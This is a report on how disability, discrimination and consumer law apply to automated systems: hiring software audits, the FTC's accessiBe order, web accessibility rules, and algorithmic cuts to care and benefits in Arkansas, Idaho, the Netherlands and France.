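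The ADA offers a way round this, because it bans criteria that screen out either "an individual with a disability" or a group. A blind applicant can show that the test did not work with her screen reader and that she could do the job. An employer can find the same fault before anyone applies by asking a few disabled people to try the test. Hughes has a harder task, because watching a ranking program work does not show whether it penalises gaps in a CV. She will probably need data on many applicants, or an expert who can run the software on CVs that differ only in their gaps.

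### New York City's audit law

New York City has the best-known law requiring employers to audit hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the kind of ratio used in the four-fifths rule by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

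Very few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test. An employer that says a recruiter always makes the final decision need not publish an audit. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report reflects an exemption or a violation.

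The city did little to find out which. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right department. Fines run from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation. The department has mostly waited for complaints from applicants, who may not know that a tool ranked them.

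The audits leave out disability. Adding it to the list would not help much, for the reasons the example shows, and could give employers a reassuring number for a test that no blind person can take. Requiring the software to be tested with screen readers, captions and extra time would be more useful. The notice to applicants must explain how to request an accommodation or another selection process, but the city's rules say employers do not have to offer another process, so a disabled applicant who needs one has to rely on the ADA.

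### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

An accommodation claim does not require statistical evidence. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman identified as D.K. She had worked for several years at Intuit, which makes TurboTax tax software, and had received good reviews. When she applied for a promotion in 2024, she had to record a video interview on HireVue's platform.

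According to the complaint, D.K. asked for human captioning and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and she received feedback to practise "active listening". Her lawyers also argue that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who speak English with an Indigenous accent or dialect, so a system that scores a transcript could mark her down for words she never said.

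Both companies reject the complaint. Intuit says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive at the time said the complaint was wrong about the technology, because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment for the interview. If that is true, the argument about biased scoring fails, but the argument about captions would remain, because an employer must provide a reasonable accommodation whether software or a person judges the recording. Intuit's records should show what she asked for and how the company responded.

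No finding, settlement or lawsuit appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The EEOC must keep such complaints confidential while it handles them, so the lack of news is weak evidence of how the case is going.

### What federal agencies withdrew and kept

By the time the EEOC received D.K.'s complaint, it had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. It did so in January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office. One of the documents, from 2022, had explained how the ADA applies to AI hiring tools, with examples involving gaps in employment and timed tests. The Justice Department's own, shorter guidance was still online in July 2026 and still referred readers to the document that the EEOC had removed. Neither text was binding, and removing one did not change the ADA. But an applicant who wants to persuade a recruiter that she is entitled to extra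 time has lost the clearest official explanation of why.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported. People whose complaints are closed can still go to court, as Mobley did, but they must pay a lawyer or persuade one to risk going unpaid. This policy should not affect D.K.'s request for captions, because refusing an accommodation is a separate form of discrimination.

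Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought a lawsuit of its own against an employer's use of AI. The closest it came was a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose application software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. The software applied a simple age limit, which an applicant exposed by reapplying with a later date of birth. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, shared among more than 200 applicants.

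An applicant cannot test for a disability proxy so easily, and she normally has only 180 days after the rejection to complain to the EEOC, or 300 days where a state agency enforces a similar law. A separate lawsuit, against the hiring software company Eightfold AI, could make it easier to find out before the deadline what happened. The plaintiffs claim that the company compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranked the applicants by their "likelihood of success". They argue that these reports fall under the laws on background checks and credit reports, which let people see what a company has recorded about them and correct it. If they win, a rejected applicant could ask for her report and see whether it mentions a year of medical leave.

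## Website accessibility sold as AI: the accessiBe order

Many ordinary websites, like some hiring tests, don't work with the screen readers that blind people use. Since 2019 the Israeli company accessiBe has sold accessWidget, a tool that it said would use AI to make any website accessible within 48 hours. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to stop making such claims without evidence and to pay $1 million. The order protects the businesses that bought the tool, while blind people who could not use those businesses' websites have to rely on disability law.

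### What an overlay does

accessWidget is an accessibility overlay, a script that a business adds to its website. The script doesn't change the site's own code. It changes the page in the visitor's browser each time the page loads. One part is a menu that lets visitors enlarge the text, raise the contrast or pause animations. The other part scans the page and tries to label images, menus, buttons and form fields so that a screen reader can read them aloud, and to make the page work without a mouse.

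The FTC's *Complaint* quotes accessiBe's advertising, which claimed that the menu met 30 per cent of the requirements of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at once and that the AI dealt with the other 70 per cent within two days. WCAG is the international technical standard on which most accessibility laws rely. To comply, a website normally has to meet every relevant criterion at levels A and AA, the lower two of three. The service cost $490 a year for a site of under 1,000 pages.

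### An example: buying a coat

Suppose a blind woman is buying a coat from an online shop that uses an overlay. When she adds it to her basket, a small message on the screen confirms this. The shop's programmer never marked the message to be read aloud, so she hears nothing and adds the coat again.

On the checkout page, the word "Phone" appears above an empty field, but the code does not connect the two. An overlay can often guess this label from the nearby text. Then a shopper who uses a screen reader skips a required field by mistake. A red warning appears, but her screen reader does not announce it, so the button seems broken to her. If she gets past that, the shop sends her to a payment company's page on a different domain, where the overlay does not run.

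The FTC's complaint lists the silent basket message, the silent warning and the inaccessible payment page among the faults on real websites with accessWidget. Software can detect that a label is missing, but working out what a field is for, or what a customer needs to hear after pressing a button, is much harder. On one mortgage calculator, sighted visitors saw a down payment of 20 per cent, but a screen reader read out "text".

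Wrong labels can also hide a fault from automated checks. One restaurant's picture of lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate had the label "cooked food on green ceramic plate". A program that only checks whether a description exists would pass the image. The FTC cites accessibility experts who say that no automated tool can determine on its own whether a website meets the standard, so a person has to test it.

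### What the FTC alleged and ordered

No judge ruled on the evidence, because accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC relied on manual tests of websites in fields such as shopping, banking and medicine, which found barriers at levels A and AA. It also cited accessiBe's own manual tests, which found errors on nearly all the websites examined. The internal results are more damaging, because they suggest that the company had reason to doubt its advertising. For the FTC's case, it was enough that accessiBe had promised full compliance for any website without the evidence to support it, even if the tool helped some people.

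According to the complaint, accessiBe also paid $1,900 for a 2020 review on Webdesigner Depot and $850 for one on uxplanet.org, both of which looked like independent articles. It sometimes asked publishers not to disclose the payment. It also hired a marketing company to produce similar reviews and push users' criticism down in Google's results.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated tools can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless the company has reliable evidence from qualified testers. The company must disclose its ties to reviewers. Before a customer pays, it must explain that the tool will not fix pages on other domains unless those domains also use it. The order normally lasts 20 years, and according to the FTC, each violation can cost the company up to $51,744. But accessiBe may keep selling the tool, and the order does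 not require it to repair any website.

The investigation took at least 29 months, from November 2022 to April 2025. The FTC's five members approved the settlement unanimously in January 2025. The agency's new leadership, which has since changed course on AI more widely, made it final without changes. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) took no position on whether disability law makes a website's owner responsible for outside pages such as the payment page. The woman buying the coat may therefore not know whom to hold responsible when she gets stuck there.

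### Who could receive the $1 million

The money was meant to refund accessiBe's customers, and the order requires the company to give the FTC the information it needs to compensate "all purchasers or subscribers to accessWidget". If refunds prove impracticable or money is left over, the FTC can spend it on related measures, such as informing consumers, and the rest goes to the US Treasury. Blind shoppers who used those customers' websites bought nothing from accessiBe, so they are not eligible for refunds.

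The payment is small even for the businesses. It would cover a refund of one year's standard subscription for about 2,040 of them. accessiBe once advertised on its home page that it had 167,743 customers, and an equal split among that many would give each about $6.

The National Federation of the Blind supported the order. In comments on the draft, UsableNet, another accessibility company, asked for the settlement to reflect the wider harm to disabled people, and Accessible Web asked for a larger payment. The FTC (2025) replied to both that the order provided "comprehensive relief overall". The FTC's position follows from its case, which was about advertising that deceived buyers.

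### accessiBe's response

accessiBe says it disagrees with the allegations and settled to avoid a long legal process. It objects that the FTC relied largely on information from 2019 to 2022 and may have used flawed testing methods. Its own and outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. The tool may well have improved since then, and the complaint does not say what share of websites had faults. But the response doesn't deal with the errors that accessiBe's own testers found.

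The company also states that no customer has ever lost a court case because the tool failed to support their website's accessibility. That claim would still be true if customers had paid to settle. The law firm Fredrikson notes that scores of companies using accessiBe have been sued over inaccessible websites. accessiBe now also offers manual testing and custom repairs, which are more likely to catch faults like the silent warning.

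### What users and independent testers report

In 2025, accessibility specialists Alison Walden and Matt Vitale studied US state government websites, some of which used overlays. The overlays did not fix the existing problems, and some made text harder to read or broke parts of the site. A year later, fewer states were using them. Walden and Vitale describe these results in *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work* (2026), from the Law Office of Lainey Feingold. Feingold is a disability rights lawyer who has long campaigned against overlays, but the findings agree with other research. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) cites studies in which overlays conflicted with screen readers, hid remaining barriers and gave website owners a false sense of compliance.

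QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2025) reports a survey in which 72 per cent of disabled respondents rated overlays negatively, though it cannot reflect any improvements since. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, points to tools and guides for blocking accessiBe's overlay, and their existence suggests that it gets in some users' way.

Overlays can still help some visitors. A person with failing eyesight who has never found her browser's zoom setting may be glad of a button that enlarges the text. A blind person gains much less, because she already has a screen reader set up to suit her.

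Newer AI tools may do better, partly because today's models describe pictures far more accurately than accessWidget did in the FTC's examples. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) uses a language model to reorganise a page's code. A web developer using this method can ask blind people to test the result before publishing it, whereas an overlay's output goes straight to the visitor.

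Other tools serve the blind user rather than the website's owner. *From Struggle to Success* presents AskEase, an assistant that gives screen-reader users step-by-step guidance without changing the page. This could help a shopper who cannot find the button for choosing a size, but not if the button only works with a mouse. An AI agent that operates the computer could get round that problem too, and *Are We There Yet?* (2026) assesses such agents for blind users. However, it is difficult for a blind user to check what the agent did. If it orders the wrong size, a sighted customer may notice on the screen, but a blind customer may have to rely on the same inaccessible page or on the agent's own report. The job applicant who relied on ChatGPT to describe test pictures had the same difficulty.

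### The American rule on government websites

Under the ADA, a disabled person can sue the owner of an inaccessible website directly. The businesses that bought accessWidget were the victims in the FTC's case, but blind customers can still sue them.

In April 2024, the Justice Department adopted a rule that sets a technical standard for state and local governments' general duty. The websites and apps they provide must meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, with limited exceptions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ Extends Compliance Deadlines for State and Local Government* (2024). According to the legal blog Healthcare Law Insights, small faults are excused if they don't affect disabled people's ability to use the site. People can complain to the federal government or sue in federal court.

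Governments serving at least 50,000 people had to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave them until 26 April 2027 and smaller governments until 26 April 2028. The department cited the burden of compliance and confusion about some provisions, the National Law Review reports. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) granted a similar delay to the organisations it funds, on the day its first deadline fell. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *ASAN Opposes the Department of Justice's Delay to Digital Accessibility* (2026) expresses "strong opposition".

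*DOJ Final Rule ADA Title II Digital Accessibility*, from the disability research centre ILRU, stresses that governments already owe disabled people equal access to their online services. A blind resident who cannot renew a permit online can therefore sue now, but until the DOJ rule applies, she has to argue about what equal access requires. Once it applies, she can point to a criterion that the form fails.

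The rule does not cover private businesses. Their customers can sue under another part of the ADA, which lets a court order repairs but not damages, and many therefore add claims under state law. The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) counts 160 new federal cases that month. In a sample of 92 complaints, 96 per cent concerned screen readers and 90 per cent sought an order to fix the site. People who had sued before brought 97 per cent of the sampled complaints, and one law firm filed about a third. Businesses often see such suits as a way to extract settlements, but the suits also account for most enforcement. A settlement helps other blind customers only if the business repairs the site.

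### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, Directive (EU) 2019/882, has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers private services such as online shops, consumer banking and e-books, as well as products such as computers and smartphones. Service companies with fewer than 10 staff and a turnover of at most 2 million euros are exempt. Each EU country must let consumers take complaints to a court or an authority, and let associations act on their behalf.

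French associations for disabled people have used this right against four large retailers, with mixed results. On 5 May 2026 a court in Lille rejected their claim against Auchan. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, reports that disabled testers had found failures in 9 of the 13 areas they assessed, and that the court called the site's accessibility "fairly low". The claim failed because the court applied the threshold in an older French law, which covers only companies with a turnover of at least 250 million euros, and Auchan's was lower. The associations have appealed. If the Lille court's reading prevails, many French shops that are too big to qualify for the European exemption could escape such claims.

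A month later the associations won against Carrefour. The company argued that it met 71 per cent of the French accessibility criteria, roughly double its score three years earlier, but on 4 June a court in Caen gave it six months to make its online shop and app fully accessible. AccessiWay, a company that sells accessibility services, puts the penalty for lateness at 500 euros a day and the damages at 10,000 euros. At that rate, a year's delay would cost Carrefour 182,500 euros, very little for a supermarket chain of its size. The deadline falls in December 2026, and there appears to be no report yet of whether Carrefour has met it.

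Authorities have been slower than the associations. *The European Accessibility Act, 15 Months In* (Davis, 2026) describes a pattern of orders and deadlines with few fines. Sweden's regulator opened its first cases in October 2025, but it looked only at each shop's home page, a product page and the search function, so a shop could pass even if no blind person could complete its checkout. Dutch regulators began audits in spring 2026, and France's consumer authority expects its first results in early 2027, according to *Accessibilité numérique* (Deboisière, 2026).

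StoreA11y's *Accessibility of French online shops* (2026) ran automated tests on 537 shops and found at least one critical error on 82 per cent of them and unlabelled form fields on 27 per cent. StoreA11y sells accessibility audits, so it benefits from bad results, but automated tests also miss faults such as the silent warning.

### Chatbots and AI assistants

Neither law has a separate category for chatbots, so coverage depends on who offers one and where. If a city puts a chatbot on its benefits page, the American rule should cover it as part of the website, even if a company made it. The rule would not cover a resident using ChatGPT to ask about the same benefits. In Europe, a shop's chatbot should count as part of its online shop if customers need it to buy something. An assistant built into a phone probably falls under the rules for the phone.

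It is less clear how far the European Accessibility Act covers a general chatbot used in its own app. The provider sells subscriptions online, so the sign-up and payment pages should count as an online shop. It is arguable whether the conversation itself is part of that service, and no court appears to have decided the question. The AI Act requires the notice that a user is talking to an AI system to meet applicable accessibility requirements, so a blind user may have a firmer right to that notice than to a chatbot she can use.

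## Care hours and benefits set by algorithm

Some of the software that governments use to allot care and benefits applies a fixed formula written by people. Other systems use a statistical model fitted to past cases. The difference matters in law because the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the EU's right to an explanation may not cover fixed formulas. It matters much less to the person affected. She sees a number of hours or a demand for money, the official she deals with usually can't say how the computer reached it, and she can't check the calculation for mistakes because nobody will show it to her.

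### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home with washing, dressing and eating. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgement to set the weekly hours, commonly up to 56, according to the legal research service Midpage (2017). In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that set the hours.

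A nurse still visited, asked a long list of questions and typed in the answers. The software scored about 60 of them and used a kind of flowchart to put the person in a category, and each category carried a fixed number of hours that the nurse could not change. InterRAI, an international group of health researchers, had designed the categories and estimated how much care people in each one need relative to the others, but the state chose the number of hours. A person could therefore lose care because the software had put her in the wrong category, or because the state had assigned too few hours to the right one. Correcting the software would help only with the first problem.

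Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. She needs help to get out of bed and to use the bathroom. Until 2016 she had 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. That year an assessor entered her answers and told her she would get 32, although her condition had not improved.

Her loss of 43 per cent matched the average cut alleged by the people who sued, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The claimants' lawyers estimate in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. State officials replied that many others had gained hours, but the claimants complained that the state never produced figures for either group.

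The state's main argument for the change was consistency. It said that nurses had played favourites, and two nurses may well give the same person different hours. But assessors still had to use their judgement to score the answers that the algorithm relied on. For some people, a three instead of a four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours of care a month.

### The errors found in court

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people on low incomes for free, sued the state in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of two clients. Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut in care from 46 hours a week to 35, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 to 32, according to Davis's newspaper report *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

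In court, De Liban asked interRAI's Brant Fries, who had helped to develop the method, to work out Jacobs's category. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours. The company that installed the system had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes-related problems. Fries later reported that the omission had counted against about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. He denied that it was an error and thought the choice between the two versions was very close, although he wrote in his report that the other was a slightly better match for Arkansas. New York also uses the version that leaves out diabetes.

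The company did accept blame for a separate error in how it coded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

An ordinary appeal was unlikely to reveal either problem. At one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural faults. Some officials still suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, though one colleague thought the state should compensate them.

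### What the Arkansas claimants won

After a three-day trial in October 2016, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* that the state had not adequately explained the cut to Jacobs, and issued a permanent injunction on that point. She lost her broader claim that the reduction itself violated the Constitution. She died eleven days after the ruling, aged 90. Legal Aid received $83,787 in fees and costs, about half of what it had asked for. Ledgerwood had already won his administrative appeal in June, also because the state had explained the cut badly.

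A better notice does not guarantee more care. Dobbs got her hours back for a while after the ruling, but the state rewrote its notices and cut her hours again. It then restored them during her appeal, at about the time the cerebral palsy fault became known.

Ledgerwood and six others filed a second case in state court in January 2017. They argued that the department had never properly told the public it would use the algorithm. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. The Associated Press (2018) reported that on 14 May 2018 Griffen banned the algorithm for everyone until the department adopted it lawfully.

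The department issued an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned that finding 5–2, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Meanwhile, the department held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018. By then, almost 2,400 applications were waiting. The department blamed the ban, saying it had left them no way to assess people, but De Liban thought the department could have let nurses set the hours again.

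A court threw the algorithm out, as the lawyers' own account says, but only for just under five months in 2018. Griffen had objected to the way the state introduced the formula, and the state fixed this by holding hearings and adopting a new rule. Political pressure did more to end its use permanently. Journalists had publicised the cuts, legislators wanted a different system, and the department switched to another method in January 2019.

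The new method found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to the lawyers' second account, also called *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Three disabled people promptly appealed and asked to keep their care during the appeal, but the state cut it anyway and left them without help for months. Ginger Elder, the first of them, sued in May 2019.

People who sue a state over Medicaid usually cannot recover money for the benefits they lost, because states have sovereign immunity. That is why the earlier cases brought care hours and better notices but no damages. Elder's lawyers sued individual officials instead. Officials normally have their own immunity, but a federal appeals court let the case continue in December 2022, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022).

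The state settled in 2023. Each of the three received $120,000, and Legal Aid received another $100,000 for fees and costs, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The state also agreed that anyone who appeals in time will automatically keep their care until the decision, unless they choose otherwise. That probably helps more people than the money, since an appeal is of little use to someone who can't get out of bed while waiting for the decision.

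### Idaho and the right to contest a calculation

The federal judge in Arkansas dealt mainly with the letters. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho went further and examined the formula.

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support at home. In 2011 a new formula cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants sued in January 2012 with the ACLU's help.

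The formula began with a base sum and added or subtracted money for each answer in the assessment. One woman's calculation started at $24,477. The software subtracted $3,191 because of her age and added $8,882 for her living situation, for a total of $30,168 before further adjustments. A participant who saw this list would know what had changed her budget, but not whether the deduction for her age was justified.

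The state had derived those amounts from its own records, which were poor. Of the 3,512 records it began with, it could use only 733, about a fifth. One of the discarded records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. State officials argued that the remaining sample was large enough to be statistically sound. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones. The state had also never checked how many people received too little.

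The state estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants an inadequate budget, or 360 to 540 of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme. It pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, which may be true but doesn't help someone whose needs are far above average. When people could still ask for a human review, officials raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the error rate, since people with bad results had the most reason to ask.

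The claimants relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars states from taking someone's property without due process of law. An appeals court had already held that their benefits counted as property. American courts decide how much process a person is due by weighing what the person could lose and the risk of a mistake against the burden of adding a safeguard.

Winmill applied this test to the assessment booklet. Assessors copied scores by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. But the state would not allow the booklet at appeal hearings because its publisher held the copyright, so a participant had to prove that the assessor had scored her wrongly without showing the scores. Winmill held that this violated the Constitution, and that a protective order could address the publisher's concerns.

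The judge held that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to improve and test it. He also required the state to give reasons when it refused an appeal at the first stage, and to write down what people had to prove. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and many could not read the notice. The state had to find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut.

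This right is stronger than a right to an explanation, because it includes the evidence and help a person needs to use the explanation. But it applies only against the state, so an American rejected by a private company's software cannot rely on it.

Idaho agreed to build a new tool but missed a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen an assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual. Judge Winmill ruled in 2023 that the manual could not stay secret, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In his *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the District of Idaho, Winmill held the state in contempt for delaying the launch without asking him. He did not blame it for choosing the assessment, since nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. As a sanction, he ordered the state to pay a year of the other side's legal costs for monitoring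 the settlement. He added that "federal courts aren't at their best" when they supervise agreements meant to reform whole departments.

The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the work as "back to square one" in January 2026. Participants still have some protection in the meantime. Each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011 until a new tool is ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, and the state pays trained helpers to assist with budget appeals. Lawmakers can still save money elsewhere. A 2026 bill proposed cutting providers' pay by $21.8 million, News From The States reported, and a protected budget is worth less to participants who can't find a provider willing to work at the lower rate.

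### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' expected income and use of care, so many payments need correcting later. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Officials had judged earlier applications correct or incorrect, and the model learned from those judgments to give each new application a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the scores were high.

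One indicator of risk was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory. Residence status affects who is entitled to the benefit, but the authority found that this did not justify treating nationality as a sign of risk.

A high score affected a parent's benefit only by prompting a review. An official asked for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and the tax authority often stopped the benefit in the meantime. If a document was missing, or the parent had not paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, a mother might have received 12,000 euros towards a bill of 13,000 and been able to prove that she had paid only 800 of the remaining 1,000. She could owe all 12,000, though a proportionate correction would have been small. If officials also decided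 that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused her an affordable payment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

The model selected some of the victims, but officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated all the parents who used them as suspects. The total number of victims therefore does not measure the harm the model did.

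The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority twice, though the fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another. The first, 2.75 million euros in December 2021, was for its use of nationality, including records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch people. The second, 3.7 million euros in April 2022, was for a blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters.

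Parents received money through a separate scheme. In December 2020 the government promised at least 30,000 euros to each parent it had wronged. Nearly 70,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Basic payments to 40,000 people come to 1.2 billion euros, about 186 times the two fines combined. The government first set aside around half a billion euros, but debt relief, payments to the children and compensation for larger losses have raised the cost to several billion. In 2025 many parents were still waiting for a decision on those larger losses.

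### The French risk score

France's national family benefits fund, the CNAF, has scored households since about 2010. Each month its software gives every household that receives benefits a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the risk that the fund is overpaying it. Households with high scores are more likely to get an inspection, in which an official may go through their bank statements.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two older versions and published its analysis in November 2023. The score rose for people who had low incomes, were out of work or spent a large part of their income on rent. It also rose for disabled adults who worked while receiving the disability allowance. The fund had withheld the version then in use, arguing that fraudsters could exploit it.

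The fund argues in its defence that the score is used only to choose whom to check, and that an official makes every decision about money. It also says it is looking for mistakes, most of which are honest. A disabled person with a job has to report her earnings every three months, and her allowance changes with them, so she has more chances to make a mistake than someone whose income never changes. On this view, the model reflects a real feature of the benefit rather than a bias against disabled people.

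That may well be correct, but the score could still be unfair. The state designed the reporting rules that produce the errors, and disabled workers then face more inspections because of them. Under discrimination law, the fund would have to show that scoring them this way is a proportionate means of finding wrong payments. Simpler reporting would be one alternative. Since March 2025, France has pre-filled income declarations for two other benefits, which should prevent some errors.

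In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and the disability association APF France handicap, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminates and breaches the GDPR. A victory would spare people future inspections, but no one would be compensated for past ones because the organisations did not ask for it.

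### How many flagged people are innocent

Even an accurate fraud score flags many honest people if fraud is rare. In an invented example, 1 per cent of a million claimants commit fraud, and the score correctly flags 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants.

| Group | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
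| All claimants | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 941,500 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, 49,500 are innocent, or about 85 per cent. An official who knows that the score is "90 per cent accurate" may assume that most of them are guilty. Even if the false alarm rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, 9,900 of the 18,900 people flagged would still be innocent.

The score is still useful. Checking people at random would find one fraudster in every hundred, while checking flagged people finds about fifteen. This is a sensible use of staff time if each check means an official spends ten minutes comparing two records. But if the authority stops benefits before checking, it takes money from 49,500 honest people to catch 9,000 fraudsters.

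The errors may also fall mostly on one group, and the overall figures would barely show it. Suppose 50,000 of the claimants are disabled people with jobs, 1 per cent of whom commit fraud. If the score wrongly flags 15 per cent of the honest ones, that is 7,425 people, compared with 2,475 at a rate of 5 per cent.

A model that learns from its own results can make this worse. If officials inspect more disabled workers, they will find more mistakes among them, including small ones they would have found in any group they inspected. Unless the fund also checks some people at random, the next version of the model may rate the group as risky because of these extra findings.

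### Who found the errors and how long people waited

Lawyers found the faults in the American formulas because lawsuits let them demand documents and question witnesses. De Liban learned within five months of filing the case that the state had miscalculated Jacobs's hours. Without the lawsuit, Jacobs could only have guessed that the software ignored diabetes.

In 2014, Dutch officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families at one agency. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept challenging the decisions, and the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament then pursued the case. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Sandra Palmen, one of the tax authority's own lawyers, had advised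 it in 2017 to compensate the families at that agency, but her superiors did not act. In December 2024 she became the minister responsible for the compensation scheme.

French campaigners had to obtain the code first, and they published their findings about 13 years after the scoring began.

People suffered less where a judge could temporarily block the cut before deciding whether the algorithm was wrong. Idaho still has no new tool more than 14 years after the lawsuit began, but an injunction has protected people's budgets for most of that time. Jacobs kept her 46 hours throughout her case. Dutch parents had to repay before they could argue their case, so some had already lost their homes by the time the state admitted its mistake.

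The same dispute has now reached Nebraska. According to the National Health Law Program, Legal Aid of Nebraska and other groups sued the state in May 2026 over an algorithm that they say cuts home care for many people. One of the groups is TechTonic Justice, which De Liban founded after leaving Arkansas.

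## Why industrial aims get more attention than individual rights

A common explanation for slow and weak enforcement is that governments give more attention to building an AI industry than to the people AI harms. Researchers can compare budgets, staff, meetings and committee seats as indirect measures of that attention.

### Money and staff

On 30 July 2026, three days after the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules took effect, the European Commission offered 10 billion euros for seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It hopes to attract another 20 billion in private investment (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). But the 10 billion includes matching funds from national governments (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*), and only about 1 billion has been committed so far,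 according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

The same amendment gave the Commission's AI Office more systems to supervise. The European Union's proposal for the amendment estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom would move from other work. At an assumed 150,000 euros per person, the 53 staff would cost about 8 million euros a year. Ireland's data protection authority, which is now responsible for OpenAI in the EU, had a budget of about 28 million euros in 2024 for all its work.

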